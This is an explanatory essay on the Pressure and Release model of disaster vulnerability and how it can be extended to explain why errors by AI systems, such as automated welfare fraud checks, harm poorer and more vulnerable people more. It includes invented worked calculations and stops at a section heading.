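# The Pressure and Release model of disasters and the uneven harm done by AI systems

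## What is the Pressure and Release model, and what does it explain?

The Pressure and Release (PAR) model explains why disasters happen and why they hurt some people far more than others. Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon, Ian Davis and Ben Wisner first published it in 1994 in *At Risk*, and the second edition (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, 2003) gives the fuller English statement. In the model, a disaster requires both a hazard, such as an earthquake or a flood, and people whom society has left badly placed to withstand it. Blaikie and his colleagues had natural hazards in mind, mostly in poor countries, but artificial intelligence (AI) also harms some people far more than others.

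The Pressure and Release (PAR) model helps explain why the same event harms some people more than others by looking at how they were living beforehand. In an invented example, an automated check on welfare claims wrongly marks two honest people as likely fraudsters and stops their payments on the same day. One has savings and a sister who is a solicitor. She appeals, waits two months and gets the money back. The other lives on the payment. He misses the rent, borrows at a high rate and loses his flat. When an official finally overturns the decision, he gets the money back but not the flat. The software made the same mistake in both cases, so the mistake alone can't explain why only he was ruined.

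### Why the authors rejected "natural disaster"

The four authors had worked in Asia, Africa and Latin America before they met. In the preface to *Vulnerabilidad* (1996), the Spanish edition of their book's first version, Blaikie, Cannon and colleagues recall a shared dissatisfaction with the view, implied by the phrase "natural disaster", that disasters were simply natural. An earthquake has natural causes, but who is asleep under a heavy roof on a steep slope when it strikes depends on wages, rents, land ownership and building codes. They saw the same view in headlines, television documentaries and the United Nations' name for the 1990s, the International Decade for Natural Disaster Reduction.

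In *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, an excerpt from the second edition, Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues report a consensus among researchers that earthquakes, eruptions, floods and cyclones had not become more frequent in recent decades, while the number of disasters and their cost had climbed steeply. They argue that if these hazards are no more frequent, human factors must be driving the increase. They accept that better reporting explains part of the rise, and that governments have a reason to declare a disaster when doing so brings foreign aid, but they think the rise was too fast for this to explain all of it. The argument is stronger for earthquakes than for weather, since a warming climate has made heatwaves and downpours more frequent.

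Critics of hazard-focused explanations also suspected that these were convenient, because people in power find it easier to pay for engineering than to redistribute land or enforce a building code against owners with influence. *Disaster vulnerability in anthropological perspective* (Faas, 2016) adds that calling a disaster temporary overlooks how many people live with insecurity every day, and that the processes behind a catastrophe often start long before it. Hazards still matter, and Wisner and colleagues call it plainly wrong to ignore the part they play.

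### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the original model, it is a natural event with a place, a time and a strength. Long records let scientists estimate the probability of hazards such as earthquakes and hurricanes. Exposure is whether, and how often, a person is within reach of the hazard. The model has no separate symbol for exposure and instead refers to the people who occupy the space and time in which the hazard strikes. Distinguishing exposure from vulnerability is still useful because many people are exposed without being especially vulnerable.

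The model centres on vulnerability, which Wisner and colleagues define as the traits and circumstances that affect how well a person or group can anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from a hazard. Anticipation happens before the event, and recovery can take years. A family that comes out of one flood without tools or seed is more vulnerable to the next. Wisner and colleagues apply the word only to people, and call buildings unsafe, slopes hazardous and economies fragile. By 2003 nearly everyone else in the field used the word more loosely, and Wisner and colleagues announced that they had stopped objecting to the looser usage.

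*At Risk* distinguishes vulnerability from poverty, though the two often go together. Heavy rain can wash away hillside houses in Topanga Canyon, a wealthy part of greater Los Angeles, as well as in the slums of Rio de Janeiro or Caracas. Fewer of the rich lose their homes, because they can pay for engineering that reduces the risk. An executive in the canyon chose to live there for the view, whereas a street trader lives on the slope because it is the closest housing to his work that he can afford. After a landslide, the executive still has insurance, credit and a salary. The trader has often lost his house, clothes, tools and stock in one night, since he kept everything at home.

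Lists of vulnerable groups also call for caution, because they can put people who face very different risks in the same category. Around San Pedro harbour in Los Angeles, researchers found many young, immigrant single mothers on low incomes living where refinery fires could send toxic smoke and where the soil would amplify an earthquake. Two miles away, other women live in mansions above the Pacific. The category "female" would include both groups. Vulnerability depends on the combination of income, age, language, immigration status and place, and it can change as people marry, grow old or change jobs.

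Capacity is the set of resources, knowledge, rights and social ties that people can use to resist harm and recover from it. The second edition of *At Risk* gives it more room because describing only people's weaknesses makes them seem like passive victims, when almost everybody has some means of self-protection. Information, for example, can be a capacity or a vulnerability. PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, warns that when officials design their messages for people who share one language, are online and trust institutions, everybody else's differences become vulnerabilities.

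In the Pressure and Release model, a hazard becomes a disaster only when it damages the livelihoods of many vulnerable people so badly that they probably can't recover without outside help. Recovery includes replacing lost objects, regaining physical and psychological health, and restoring the social relations people need to use what they have.

### From root causes to unsafe conditions

Vulnerability has causes of its own. The authors arrange them in a chain of three layers and call the whole the progression of vulnerability.

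Root causes are the factors furthest from the event. They are long-established economic, political and demographic processes that determine who gets resources and protection. Blaikie and colleagues include legal definitions of rights, relations between men and women, and control of the police and the army. Under these arrangements, people at the margins have less secure livelihoods, and governments give them low priority for protection. Root causes can be very old. Blaikie and colleagues cite Oliver-Smith, who traced Peru's 1970 earthquake disaster back five hundred years, to the Spanish conquest of the Inca empire and the decay of Inca ways of living with environmental risk.

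Dynamic pressures are the processes through which root causes affect particular places. Examples include rapid urban growth, war, epidemic disease, foreign debt, export promotion, mining, deforestation, and the cuts in health and welfare spending that came with international loans in the 1980s. Migration is another, because when young men with building skills leave for the city or go abroad, their villages lose the labour and knowledge that kept houses sound. Whether a process counts as a root cause or a dynamic pressure depends on its age. The Spanish decision in 1521 to build on a drained lake bed is a root cause of Mexico City's earthquake risk, while recent urban growth, there or elsewhere, is a dynamic pressure.

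Unsafe conditions are the specific circumstances in which people are vulnerable when a hazard arrives. For example, people may live on dangerous ground, be unable to afford a safe building, have no effective building code, fish the open sea in small boats, or keep so little food that any interruption leaves them hungry. The scheme has since appeared in official guidance, such as PreventionWeb's, which traces dangerous locations, poor housing and ill-health to historical, political and institutional processes.

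A study by the model's developers traces the causes of unsafe housing in the Karakoram mountains of northern Pakistan. Families there used to build in stone, with timber bands at intervals to hold the walls together. Later they switched to concrete without understanding how to tie steel to concrete or roofs to walls, and they built on steep slopes to save the flat land for crops. Behind these unsafe conditions lay shortages of timber and carpenters. A growing population and commercial loggers had cleared the forests, and many carpenters had left for Karachi, Islamabad or the Gulf, where pay was twenty times higher. They left by the Karakoram Highway, which China had built in the 1970s because of its alliance with Pakistan and Cold War rivalry in the region. The Pakistani government, short of foreign currency, encouraged men to work abroad and send money home.

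Blaikie and colleagues admit that the links in such a chain become less definite towards the root causes, and that reliable evidence for them is rare. Engineers can test whether a wall is weak, but there is no way to test what would have happened in Pakistan without the highway.

### Guatemala and Lake Nyos

The earthquake that struck Guatemala on 4 February 1976 was so unequal in its effects that a journalist called it a "class-quake". Death rates were highest among slum dwellers in Guatemala City and among Mayan people in impoverished towns and hamlets. Middle-class homes were sturdier and stood on safer ground, and their owners recovered more easily.

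In the model's terms, the unsafe conditions were flimsy houses on steep slopes. Building failure accounts for more than 95 per cent of earthquake deaths in general, and these houses were deadlier because the earthquake came at night, when people may sleep through the first tremors and lie exposed to falling debris. The dynamic pressure is one that Wisner and colleagues describe in cities generally, where people without land or steady pay settle in ravines and on hillsides because they can afford that land and it is within reach of work. The root causes lie in a history of political violence and injustice, which led one writer of the time to call the country a "permanent disaster".

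Years of civil war and genocide against the rural Mayan majority followed Guatemala's 1976 earthquake, ending only in 1996. Soldiers herded hundreds of thousands of Mayans into new settlements, and others fled to remote mountains or to camps in Mexico. Many ended up in more dangerous places than the ones they had left, which shows how one disaster and its aftermath can make people more vulnerable to the next.

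Lake Nyos in Cameroon is the contrasting case. In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide bubbled up from the lake, spread into the surrounding villages and killed 1,700 people in their sleep. The district was long settled and had good farmland, and rich and poor died alike. Wisner and colleagues place the disaster at the natural end of a range from natural to social causes, and say such cases are rare.

If vulnerability decides who suffers in a disaster, deaths should follow social lines, as they did in Guatemala. Cases where they do not are useful because they test the model. In those cases the hazard itself explains most of what happened, and the remedy changes too. At Lake Nyos, where better housing or larger savings would have saved nobody, engineers later reduced the hazard by putting pipes into the water to vent the gas safely.

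### R = H × V

Wisner and colleagues summarize their argument as R = H × V, where R is the risk of disaster, H the hazard and V vulnerability. Because H and V are multiplied, the risk is zero if either one is zero. A slum of flimsy houses on ground that never shakes will have no earthquake disaster, however vulnerable its residents are. If H and V were added instead, the formula would still give that slum some risk. Even a violent hazard poses no risk of disaster where vulnerability is zero, though Wisner and colleagues add that zero vulnerability is only a theoretical case.

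An earthquake under an empty desert also gives a risk of zero, in this case because nobody is exposed. The formula has no separate term for exposure. In the model's verbal definition, risk is a function of the hazard and of the number of people, each more or less vulnerable to it, who are there when it strikes. V therefore has to cover both how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are.

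*At Risk* calls the formula R = H × V (risk equals hazard times vulnerability) a pseudo-equation. The label fits because scientists can give H a probability and a magnitude, but V has no unit. V combines things such as income, health, legal status and friends, and in 2003 researchers were still debating whether it could be quantified. "Twice as vulnerable" therefore has no definite meaning, and nobody can multiply H by V to get an expected number of deaths. The two terms also aren't independent, as a calculation would need them to be. People who clear a forest upstream make floods worse, so social processes alter H, and each disaster changes its survivors' V. Some versions of the formula divide by capacity, which adds a missing factor but doesn't solve the problem of units. The formula is shorthand for the claim that risk requires both a hazard and vulnerable people.

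### Release

In the Pressure and Release model, a disaster works like a nutcracker, with people caught between a hazard on one side and the processes that make them vulnerable on the other. Release means easing that pressure, and since nobody can stop an earthquake, this has to be done by reducing vulnerability. In theory, this reverses the progression of vulnerability. Governments and citizens change the root causes, which weakens the dynamic pressures and makes conditions safer, so the same hazard does less damage.

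In practice, most efforts begin with unsafe conditions, the link in the chain closest to the disaster. The 1970 cyclone in what is now Bangladesh killed between 300,000 and 700,000 people, depending on the estimate. Afterwards, the Red Crescent trained thousands of volunteers with radios to pass on warnings, and the authorities built public storm shelters. A bigger cyclone in April 1991 killed tens of thousands, far fewer than in 1970. Blaikie and colleagues welcome these measures but call them inadequate. The country had only 302 of the 10,000 shelters it needed, at a cost of $5,000 each, and nobody was addressing the causes further back in the chain that put so many poor people on low, exposed land.

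Their figures support the modest measures more strongly than their conclusion does. Warnings and shelters seem to have saved a great many lives while the root causes stayed as they were, even if tide, timing and the storm's path account for part of the difference. The missing shelters would have cost about $50 million. Their argument does, however, give a reason to expect the danger to come back. In their chapter on earthquakes, they observe that officials who make particular buildings safe without asking why people build dangerously have treated a symptom, and lives remain at risk in all the other buildings.

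### The Access model

*At Risk*, the book that introduced PAR, describes the model as static and adds the Access model to follow what happens to households over time. A household starts with resources such as land, animals, tools, savings and skills, and with attributes such as sex or caste that open some kinds of work and close others. Each way of earning a living has entry requirements, and the best-paid ways usually have the highest. The household takes the work open to it, earns, spends, and ends the season with a surplus or a deficit, which changes the resources it has for the next season. A disaster interrupts this cycle by destroying resources, and it can also change the terms on which people get them, as when the price of food jumps.

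Blaikie and colleagues illustrate the idea with an example from the researcher Winchester, about two families living 100 metres apart on the coast of Andhra Pradesh in south-east India. The richer family has a brick house, six draught animals, three acres of good rice land and a small grain business with a truck. The poorer family has a thatch-and-pole house, one ox, a calf and half an acre of badly irrigated land, with sharecropping rights to a little more. When a cyclone comes, the richer farmer hears the warning on the radio and drives his family and valuables away. He loses his roof, part of the house, three animals and his crop. The poorer family loses its younger child, the house, both animals and the crop.

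The rich family then spends 6,000 rupees of savings, rebuilds within a week, replaces the cattle and replants. The poor family needs 100 rupees for a new house, which it has to borrow from a moneylender at a ruinous rate. It has to hire oxen to plough when many neighbours want them too, and it plants late. It goes hungry for eight months. The rich family lost more in money terms, but the poor family lost a far larger share of what it had and began the next season in debt. This is an example of the "ratchet effect", a borrowed term for the way each shock leaves a household less able to withstand the next.

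That example is illustrative, but Winchester also collected figures on the region's 1977 cyclone. The cyclone killed between 23 and 27 per cent of small and marginal farmers and fishermen, compared with 3 to 4 per cent of large farmers and officials. Large landowners lost the most property but recovered fastest, and four years later they were better off than before the storm. By then, fishermen and landless labourers had barely recovered.

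A test of the approach in Nepal gave a more mixed result. In the 1970s, a team that included Blaikie surveyed 667 rural households and simulated how they would fare over the following years. Eight years later, researchers returned to the 100 most vulnerable. The simulation had done well at identifying the households that kept their resources but badly with the poorest, who were doing better than predicted. People had found ways of coping and had informal safety nets that the team had left out. The error shows why assessments of vulnerability should consider people's capacity to cope as well as their assets.

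### Deaths per disaster

Wisner and colleagues reproduce a table of International Red Cross figures on 2,557 disasters triggered by natural events between 1991 and 2000. It sorts countries by the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines health, education and income.

| Level of human development | Deaths per disaster | Loss per disaster (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,052 | 79 |
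| Medium | 145 | 209 |
| High | 23 | 636 |

The average disaster in a country with low development killed about 46 times as many people as one in a country with high development, but caused about an eighth as much financial damage. Low-development countries lost about 13 lives for every million dollars of damage, while high-development countries lost one life for every 28 million. The two families in Andhra Pradesh differed in the same way. Who appears to have suffered most depends on the measure, since the worst disasters by dollars lost happen in rich countries.

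The table is weaker evidence for the PAR model than it looks. It gives deaths per disaster, not per person exposed, and it does not hold the hazard constant. Drought and famine caused about 87 per cent of the deaths from natural hazards in the twentieth century, so a group of countries with more droughts would have more deaths per disaster whatever its social arrangements. One enormous event can also raise a group's average for the decade. National figures don't show which citizens died, and the counts are uncertain. Even in the United States, which keeps good records, the death toll for the 1994 earthquake in Northridge, California, ranges from 33 to more than 150 depending on who defines an earthquake death.

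The United Nations Development Programme tested more than 200 possible indicators against deaths between 1980 and 1999 and found that the Human Development Index was the best predictor. This makes the association hard to dismiss but doesn't explain the mechanism. Winchester's comparison is better evidence of the mechanism because the farmers and labourers he compared lived through the same storm.

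### What counts as AI-caused harm

AI-caused harm is loss or injury to which an AI system's error, design, deployment or misuse contributed. The system seldom does the damage alone. In the invented case of the two claimants, someone had to decide that a flag was enough to stop a payment, and a landlord had to evict. Harm can also occur without a malfunction. An agency's software may work exactly as its makers intended, but if the agency accepts appeals only through an app, it shuts out people without a smartphone. Misuse includes a fraudster cloning a relative's voice to ask for money. People may lose income, liberty, health, reputation or a home.

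In these cases, the hazard is the failure or harmful use of the system, and exposure is whether and how often the system can affect a person's affairs. Vulnerability and capacity mean the same as in the flood plain example. Applying the model to AI systems extends it beyond its original scope, and the book leaves out technological hazards altogether. The two claimants faced the same hazard, one false positive each, meaning that a system wrongly flagged an honest case. The savings, the solicitor and the rent falling due all predated the flags.

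## Does the model apply to hazards that people make?

In the second edition of *At Risk*, Wisner and colleagues accepted that vulnerability assessment is relevant to disasters with technological causes, but they left those disasters out of the book because their hazards are not natural in origin. They excluded Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear power station that exploded in 1986, along with oil spills and the dumping of nuclear waste. They also excluded nuclear war, because people produce it directly.

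The book excludes hazards that people make because its purpose was to challenge the idea that disasters are natural. Readers would already have accepted that people were responsible for a leak at a chemical factory, so there was little point in demonstrating it. This reason for the exclusion leaves open whether the model would work for such hazards.

The book treats technology mostly as something that changes people's vulnerability to natural hazards. A new road can draw a village's builders away, as the Karakoram Highway did, but it can also bring in food during a drought. The high-yielding grains of the Green Revolution shifted the risk of drought and flood from "modern" farmers to landless labourers, who lost the use of common land and came to depend on wages that a flood could interrupt. An AI system could fit the model in the same way if it replaced some of those labourers and left them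 with less savings when a flood came. But software that wrongly marks an honest claimant as a fraudster is itself the hazard.

### Bhopal

Wisner and colleagues make a partial exception for the Bhopal disaster in India, which they place at the limits of their kind of analysis. On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide factory run by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide released 28 to 30 tons of toxic chemicals over the city while people slept. *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2024) reproduces the Indian government's count of 15,248 people killed and 554,895 injured. Labib's *Learning (and Unlearning) from Failures* gives much lower figures of around 3,400 killed and 200,000 injured.

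The model explains well why so many poor people lived beside the plant. High rents and long distances to work led squatters to settle densely around the factory, just as they push poor families onto hillsides elsewhere.

The gas is harder to fit into the PAR model, which has a chain of social causes behind vulnerability but none behind the hazard. At Bhopal the hazard had social causes too. The plant was losing money, and Labib describes cuts to staff, maintenance and training. Company auditors warned in May 1982 that the plant could release toxic material. Workers protested about safety that year, and the three most active union leaders lost their jobs. By the night of the accident, the system that should have kept the chemical cool had no refrigerant, the tank alarms did not work, and the equipment for neutralizing or burning off escaping gas was idle or broken. About a tonne of water got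 into a storage tank, and nothing stopped the reaction that followed.

The model has no place for these facts because they are causes of H rather than V, even though the budget cuts look like a dynamic pressure and the dead alarms like an unsafe condition. Researchers on industrial accidents have long studied such causes. Turner and Pidgeon, whom the European Commission's Joint Research Centre cites on chemical accidents, trace many disasters to social or administrative failures, alone or combined with technical ones.

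Labib lists the fact that people living near the plant had no idea how dangerous it was. This belongs on both the hazard and vulnerability sides of the model, because the company that ran the plant was responsible for the hazard and had also left its neighbours less able to protect themselves from it.

### Disaster-risk concepts in work on AI

Several researchers have applied terms from disaster research to AI. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, find this definition too coarse for anyone who wants to reduce a risk. They therefore split risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as disaster researchers do, and ask which of the three matters most in a given case.

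Software that looks for skin cancer is one of their high-hazard cases, because a missed cancer can kill even if the software is more accurate than a doctor. For recommender systems, which choose the videos, adverts and products people see online, the main component of risk is exposure. A single bad recommendation does little damage, but these systems reach almost everyone who uses the big platforms, so worries about privacy, addiction and manipulation apply on a huge scale.

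Social robots are the paper's example of high vulnerability. These machines respond to people's emotions, and some care homes and schools use them with older people and autistic children. A robot could malfunction and injure someone, but its usual errors are social, such as misreading a feeling. Few people are exposed, because the robots work in small, controlled settings. The concern is that their users are very young or very old.

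Zanotti and colleagues assign these levels by judgement, and the robot case could be rated differently. A robot that talked a confused resident into buying things would be a serious hazard in the same small room. Still, the three components are useful because each suggests its own remedies. For example, age limits on social networks reduce exposure, while spam filters make users less vulnerable.

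The hardest case they consider is the large language model, which can write software, summarize medical notes or produce disinformation. With such a wide range of uses, it may pose hazards that nobody has thought of yet, and so nobody can reduce them. They suggest keeping these models out of critical uses such as diagnosis, and releasing them to a limited number of people first while watching what happens. They concede that a small trial could miss harms that appear only when a whole society uses a system.

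*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the factors of hazard, exposure and vulnerability from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. It adds a fourth factor from later climate research, response, meaning the measures already in place to reduce the risk. Each factor has "drivers". For AI, the drivers of hazard include biased data and opaque models, and the drivers of vulnerability include income, education, ethnicity, health and a lack of supervisory bodies.

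The drivers can add up, strengthen one another or trigger one another, and a driver of one factor can interact with a driver of another. In an example from Novelli and colleagues, software misdiagnoses skin cancer in a country where outdated liability law doesn't settle who is responsible, which makes the patient's position worse. They would use the method to put the same AI system in different risk categories under the AI Act, depending on the situation in which people use it. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) takes up the same four factors. Novelli and colleagues mainly treat values and rights, such as privacy and equality, as the things exposed, which makes it harder to see which people get hurt.

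In *Artificial intelligence, human vulnerability and multi-level resilience*, Teo (2025) argues that legal protection usually depends on knowing in advance who is vulnerable and how, whereas AI systems can draw inferences from data that create weaknesses nobody foresaw. In a hypothetical case, a shop's software learns that people who browse late at night after a bereavement will pay more. These customers belong to no protected group and may not know that they have been overcharged. Teo proposes treating "algorithmic vulnerability" as a condition everyone now shares, building on the legal theorist Martha Fineman's idea that all human beings are vulnerable.

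Teo's argument challenges the PAR model's order of events, in which vulnerability builds up before the hazard arrives. It is also limited, because a condition that everyone shares cannot explain why one person loses a flat and another gets the money back. An account of AI harm needs to cover both the weaknesses a system creates and the unequal ones that already exist.

Readers from disaster research may misread "vulnerability" in the AI literature, where it often means a weakness in the software. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* (2023), a survey of assessment frameworks, defines hazard and exposure much as disaster researchers do, but treats vulnerability as a characteristic of the AI system. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) gives an AI system or one of its components as an example of what can be vulnerable. An assessor who followed these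 definitions could record every flaw in a fraud detector without asking whether the people it flags have savings.

Cyber security has a similar problem. In *Making cyber security more resilient*, Dunn Cavelty, Eriksen and Scharte (2023) object that the concept of resilience was designed for systems, which makes it easy to overlook how much individuals and communities differ in their ability to cope.

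Research that does look at people tends to describe who is vulnerable and say less about how they became so. Zanotti and colleagues call older adults and children the prototypical vulnerable populations, though they add in a footnote that AI may require a new list. Novelli and colleagues briefly attribute vulnerability to connected social processes that marginalize people, but the drivers they list mostly describe people as they are at the time of the assessment.

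An analyst using the PAR model would trace the causes further back. In a hypothetical care home, residents spend most of the day alone with a robot for company. They are vulnerable partly because of their age and partly because the home has two carers for thirty residents. It is short of carers because the local council froze its fees and staff left for better pay. In the model's terms, the freeze is a dynamic pressure, and it is also why the home bought the robot.

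### When the hazard depends on who is vulnerable

The council's decision produced both the vulnerability and the hazard, whereas the PAR model treats them as separate pressures on the same people. This is the main difficulty in applying the model to AI. The institutions that build, buy and direct AI systems are often the ones whose policies make people vulnerable, so how a system treats people can depend on how vulnerable they are.

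A small calculation with invented figures shows why this matters. An automated check covers 100,000 people, and vulnerability is measured as the number of months' income a person loses after a wrongful flag. Half the people have a vulnerability of 3, and the system wrongly flags 4 per cent of them in a year. The other half have a vulnerability of 1, and the system wrongly flags 1 per cent of them.

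| Group | People | Wrongly flagged | Months' income lost per flag | Total months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More vulnerable half | 50,000 | 2,000 (4%) | 3 | 6,000 |
| Less vulnerable half | 50,000 | 500 (1%) | 1 | 500 |
| Everyone, added up | 100,000 | 2,500 (2.5%) | 2.6 | 6,500 |

The average hazard is 2.5 per cent and the average vulnerability is 2. Multiplying the two averages gives a risk of 0.05 months' income per person, or 5,000 months in all. The true average is 0.065, or 6,500 months. The missing 0.015 is the covariance of H and V, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

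average of (H × V) = average H × average V + covariance of H and V

The covariance can be checked by multiplying each half's distance from the average H by its distance from the average V. For the more vulnerable half, this is (0.04 − 0.025) × (3 − 2) = 0.015. For the other half, it is (0.01 − 0.025) × (1 − 2) = 0.015. The covariance is the average of the two, 0.015. If H and V were unrelated, it would be zero and multiplying the averages would give the right answer.

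The covariance also affects who bears the loss. If the system spread the same 2,500 errors evenly, the more vulnerable half would lose 3,750 of 5,000 months, or 75 per cent. With the uneven rates, they lose 92 per cent of all the months lost. Vulnerability alone makes their average loss three times that of the other half, and the difference in error rates raises this to twelve times.

The covariance can also be negative. If the system wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the more vulnerable half and 4 per cent of the rest, the true average risk would be 0.035, and multiplying the averages would overstate it. Software that a tax authority used mainly on wealthy people's returns might produce that pattern.

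Assessing a system with one error rate and one typical loss gives 0.05. The AI Act makes this mistake easy because it defines risk as the combination of probability and severity. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), neither the Act's original impact assessment nor the Commission's recent guidelines set out a specific method for calculating risk.

The formula R = H × V still works if each group has its own H and the risks for all the groups are added up. This requires knowing how often the system is wrong about each group, and so finding out which of the people it flagged were innocent.

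Adding up the groups gives the right total but does not explain why the rates differ. H and V can rise together even when nobody intends to harm vulnerable people. A public agency usually has longer records on people who have claimed benefits than on people who never have, so a system trained on those records may flag poorer people as suspicious more often. A system may also be trained mostly on data from one group. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) gives the example of facial recognition trained mainly on white faces and used in a multi-ethnic place, where it would recognize people who are not white less accurately. This is a difference in hazard, because the camera makes more mistakes about some passers-by than others. The paper counts it as a limit on exposure, although everyone who walks past the camera is exposed.

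The buyer's choice of whom to check also affects who is harmed. A welfare agency that buys fraud-detection software will use it on people who need benefits, as the Dutch tax authority did with parents claiming childcare benefit. Other systems exist to harm particular people. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) calls this "harm by design" and includes apps that make fake nude images of real people without their consent. The victims of these apps are overwhelmingly women and girls.

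The ratchet effect can operate here too. A person who misses rent after a wrongful flag now has arrears on record. If another agency's software treats arrears as a warning sign, the first error raises both the person's vulnerability (V) and the chance of a second error (H).

### Floods have human causes too

Defenders of the model can reply that natural hazards were never independent of society, and Wisner and colleagues give examples. Hurricane Mitch killed an estimated 27,000 people in Central America in 1998, mostly through floods and landslides that better forest cover could have prevented. In Algiers in 2001, heavy rain caused a deadly mudslide. The authorities had made the flood worse by cutting and burning the forest above the city and blocking the storm drains, to deny hiding places to people they called terrorists.

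Land prices also push poor people onto low ground, so high exposure and high vulnerability go together in a flood, as they do in the hypothetical fraud check. Zanotti and colleagues warn against dividing risks too neatly into natural and technological, since many have mixed origins.

This reply defeats the claim that only AI breaks the separation between hazard and vulnerability. If breaking it were a reason to reject the model for AI, it would also be a reason to reject it for many floods. Hazard and vulnerability still combine differently in the two cases. The Algiers authorities made the flood worse for whoever lived below the forest, but they could not send the mud to particular houses according to the owners' savings or nationality. An AI system can treat next-door neighbours differently because it uses information about each of them, some of which describes how vulnerable they are.

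Bhopal was similar to Algiers in this respect. People caused the leak, and poor people lived closest to it, but the escaped gas spread regardless of anyone's income. The closest natural parallel to a targeted system may be a dam operator who opens the gates to save a city and floods the villages downstream, because the operator chooses who gets hurt, though only by location.

Some AI failures are more like an ordinary flood. Suppose a fault in the software that approves card payments blocks every card in a country for three hours. The hazard is the same for everyone, and the harm depends on who has cash at home and who needs to buy medicine that evening. The original model fits this case almost unchanged. An assessor therefore has to find out, for each system, whether more vulnerable people face more frequent or more serious errors. If they do, the model needs a second chain of causes leading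 to the hazard, and the assessor should look for causes that the two chains share, as in the invented care home.

### When the hazard has an owner

People can sometimes remove a hazard that they have made, so release doesn't depend only on reducing vulnerability. Zanotti and colleagues contrast volcanoes, which people can only avoid or prepare for, with asbestos, which several countries have banned. They add that some technological hazards, such as carbon dioxide emissions, can still be hard to remove. AI systems also vary in how easily people can remove them. An agency can stop using its own fraud check within a day, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

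When the owner can withdraw the system, H can fall to zero while everyone stays as poor as before. In the invented example, this would save 6,500 months' income a year without any change to wages, savings or legal aid. Novelli and colleagues point out that anyone who defends a ban must also consider the risks of whatever replaces the banned system. Caseworkers might wrongly flag the same families. Even if they didn't, those families would still be one missed payment from eviction when the next hazard came, such as another agency's software or a rent rise.

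Finding the owner can also be difficult, because one company may develop a system, another organization may deploy it and someone else may use it. Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and identified six ways harm comes about: harm by design, misuse, attacks on AI systems, AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which is an unintended result of using a system in a particular setting.

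The categories matter because they differ in who intends the harm. When a user misuses a system, the user intends it, whereas in harm by design the developer does too. The database depends on press reports, so it probably underrepresents undramatic integration harms. Hoffmann also admits that it is often hard to separate intended from unintended harm, since some developers and deployers ignore consequences they could easily have foreseen.

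An identifiable owner can be held liable, and so has a reason to dispute what happened. After Bhopal, Union Carbide's consultants concluded that one person had sabotaged the plant, while the Indian government's scientific council blamed corporate negligence. Both agreed that the alarms and safety equipment had not been working. Forty years later, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin, the Indian government and Dow Chemical, which bought Union Carbide in 2001, were still disputing who should clean up the site.

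Compensation also depended on identifying the victims. According to the United Nations University, poor medical and legal records made this impossible when the government offered interim payments of 200 rupees a month. Officials instead declared 37 wards of the city "gas affected" and made everyone living there eligible, although Bhopal's population had nearly doubled in the seven years since the leak. Gas leaves burned eyes and damaged lungs, but someone harmed by an AI system may have even less evidence, because a refusal letter may look the same whether or not software played any part in the decision.

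Liability also raises a problem about blame. Teo considers the objection that if everyone is vulnerable, harm may seem to be nobody's fault. The PAR model is open to a similar objection, because it traces a person's ruin back through rents, wages and old laws, and a defendant in court could point to these other causes. In the invented case of the two claimants, the agency that stopped the payments could say that the man who lost his flat was already close to eviction. The model would support that claim and help explain why he was. But an agency that pays benefits knows that many recipients have nothing else to live on, and this one still chose to stop the money before anyone had checked the flag.

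## At which points does harm from an AI system become unequal?

An AI system can harm one group of people more than another for four reasons. It may check the group's members more often, or be wrong about them more often. The same error may harm them more, and they may recover less of what they lose. The invented fraud check on 100,000 people used a single figure, months of income lost per flag, which combined the harm from an error with the chance of undoing it. Separating the two makes it easier to see where an unequal result comes from and what would change it.

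For each group, the four quantities multiply:

expected lasting loss per person = exposure × error rate × loss × (1 − share recovered)

Exposure is the share of the group that the system checks. The error rate is the share of those people it gets wrong. Loss is the average harm from an error, and the share recovered is the part of that loss that people eventually get back. Each quantity is measured only among the people who remain after the previous step, so the multiplication is exact and needs no covariance term. In the PAR model's terms, the error rate belongs to the hazard, while loss and recovery depend on vulnerability and capacity. Exposure, which R = H × V includes in V, has its own term. The formula extends the published model, and Wisner and colleagues do not use it.

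Suppose a benefits agency uses software to check claims from two groups of people, all of them honest. The figures here are invented. The software wrongly flags 2 per cent of the people it checks in each group, and each person flagged gets a demand for 3,000 euros. The agency checks 40 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B. It later reverses 25 per cent of the errors in group A and 75 per cent in group B, and refunds those people in full.

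| | Group A | Group B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Error rate | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Loss per error | €3,000 | €3,000 | 1 |
| Share not recovered | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| Expected lasting loss per person | €18 | €1.50 | 12 |

Among 10,000 people in group A, the agency checks 4,000, wrongly flags 80 and leaves 60 out of pocket. Among 10,000 in group B, it checks 1,000, wrongly flags 20 and leaves five out of pocket. The software is equally accurate for both groups, wrongly flagging 2% of the people checked, but the loss per person is twelve times as high in group A. A factor of four comes from exposure, because more people are checked, and a factor of three from recovery, because a larger share of those wrongly flagged stay out of pocket.

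Halving the software's error rate would halve both groups' losses, to 9 euros for group A and 75 cents for group B, but the ratio would stay at twelve to one. Checking group A as rarely as group B would, on its own, reduce the ratio to three to one. Reversing the same share of errors for both groups would, on its own, reduce it to four to one. To close the gap through accuracy alone, the agency would need software with an error rate for group A one twelfth of its rate for group B.

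### Who is subject to the system

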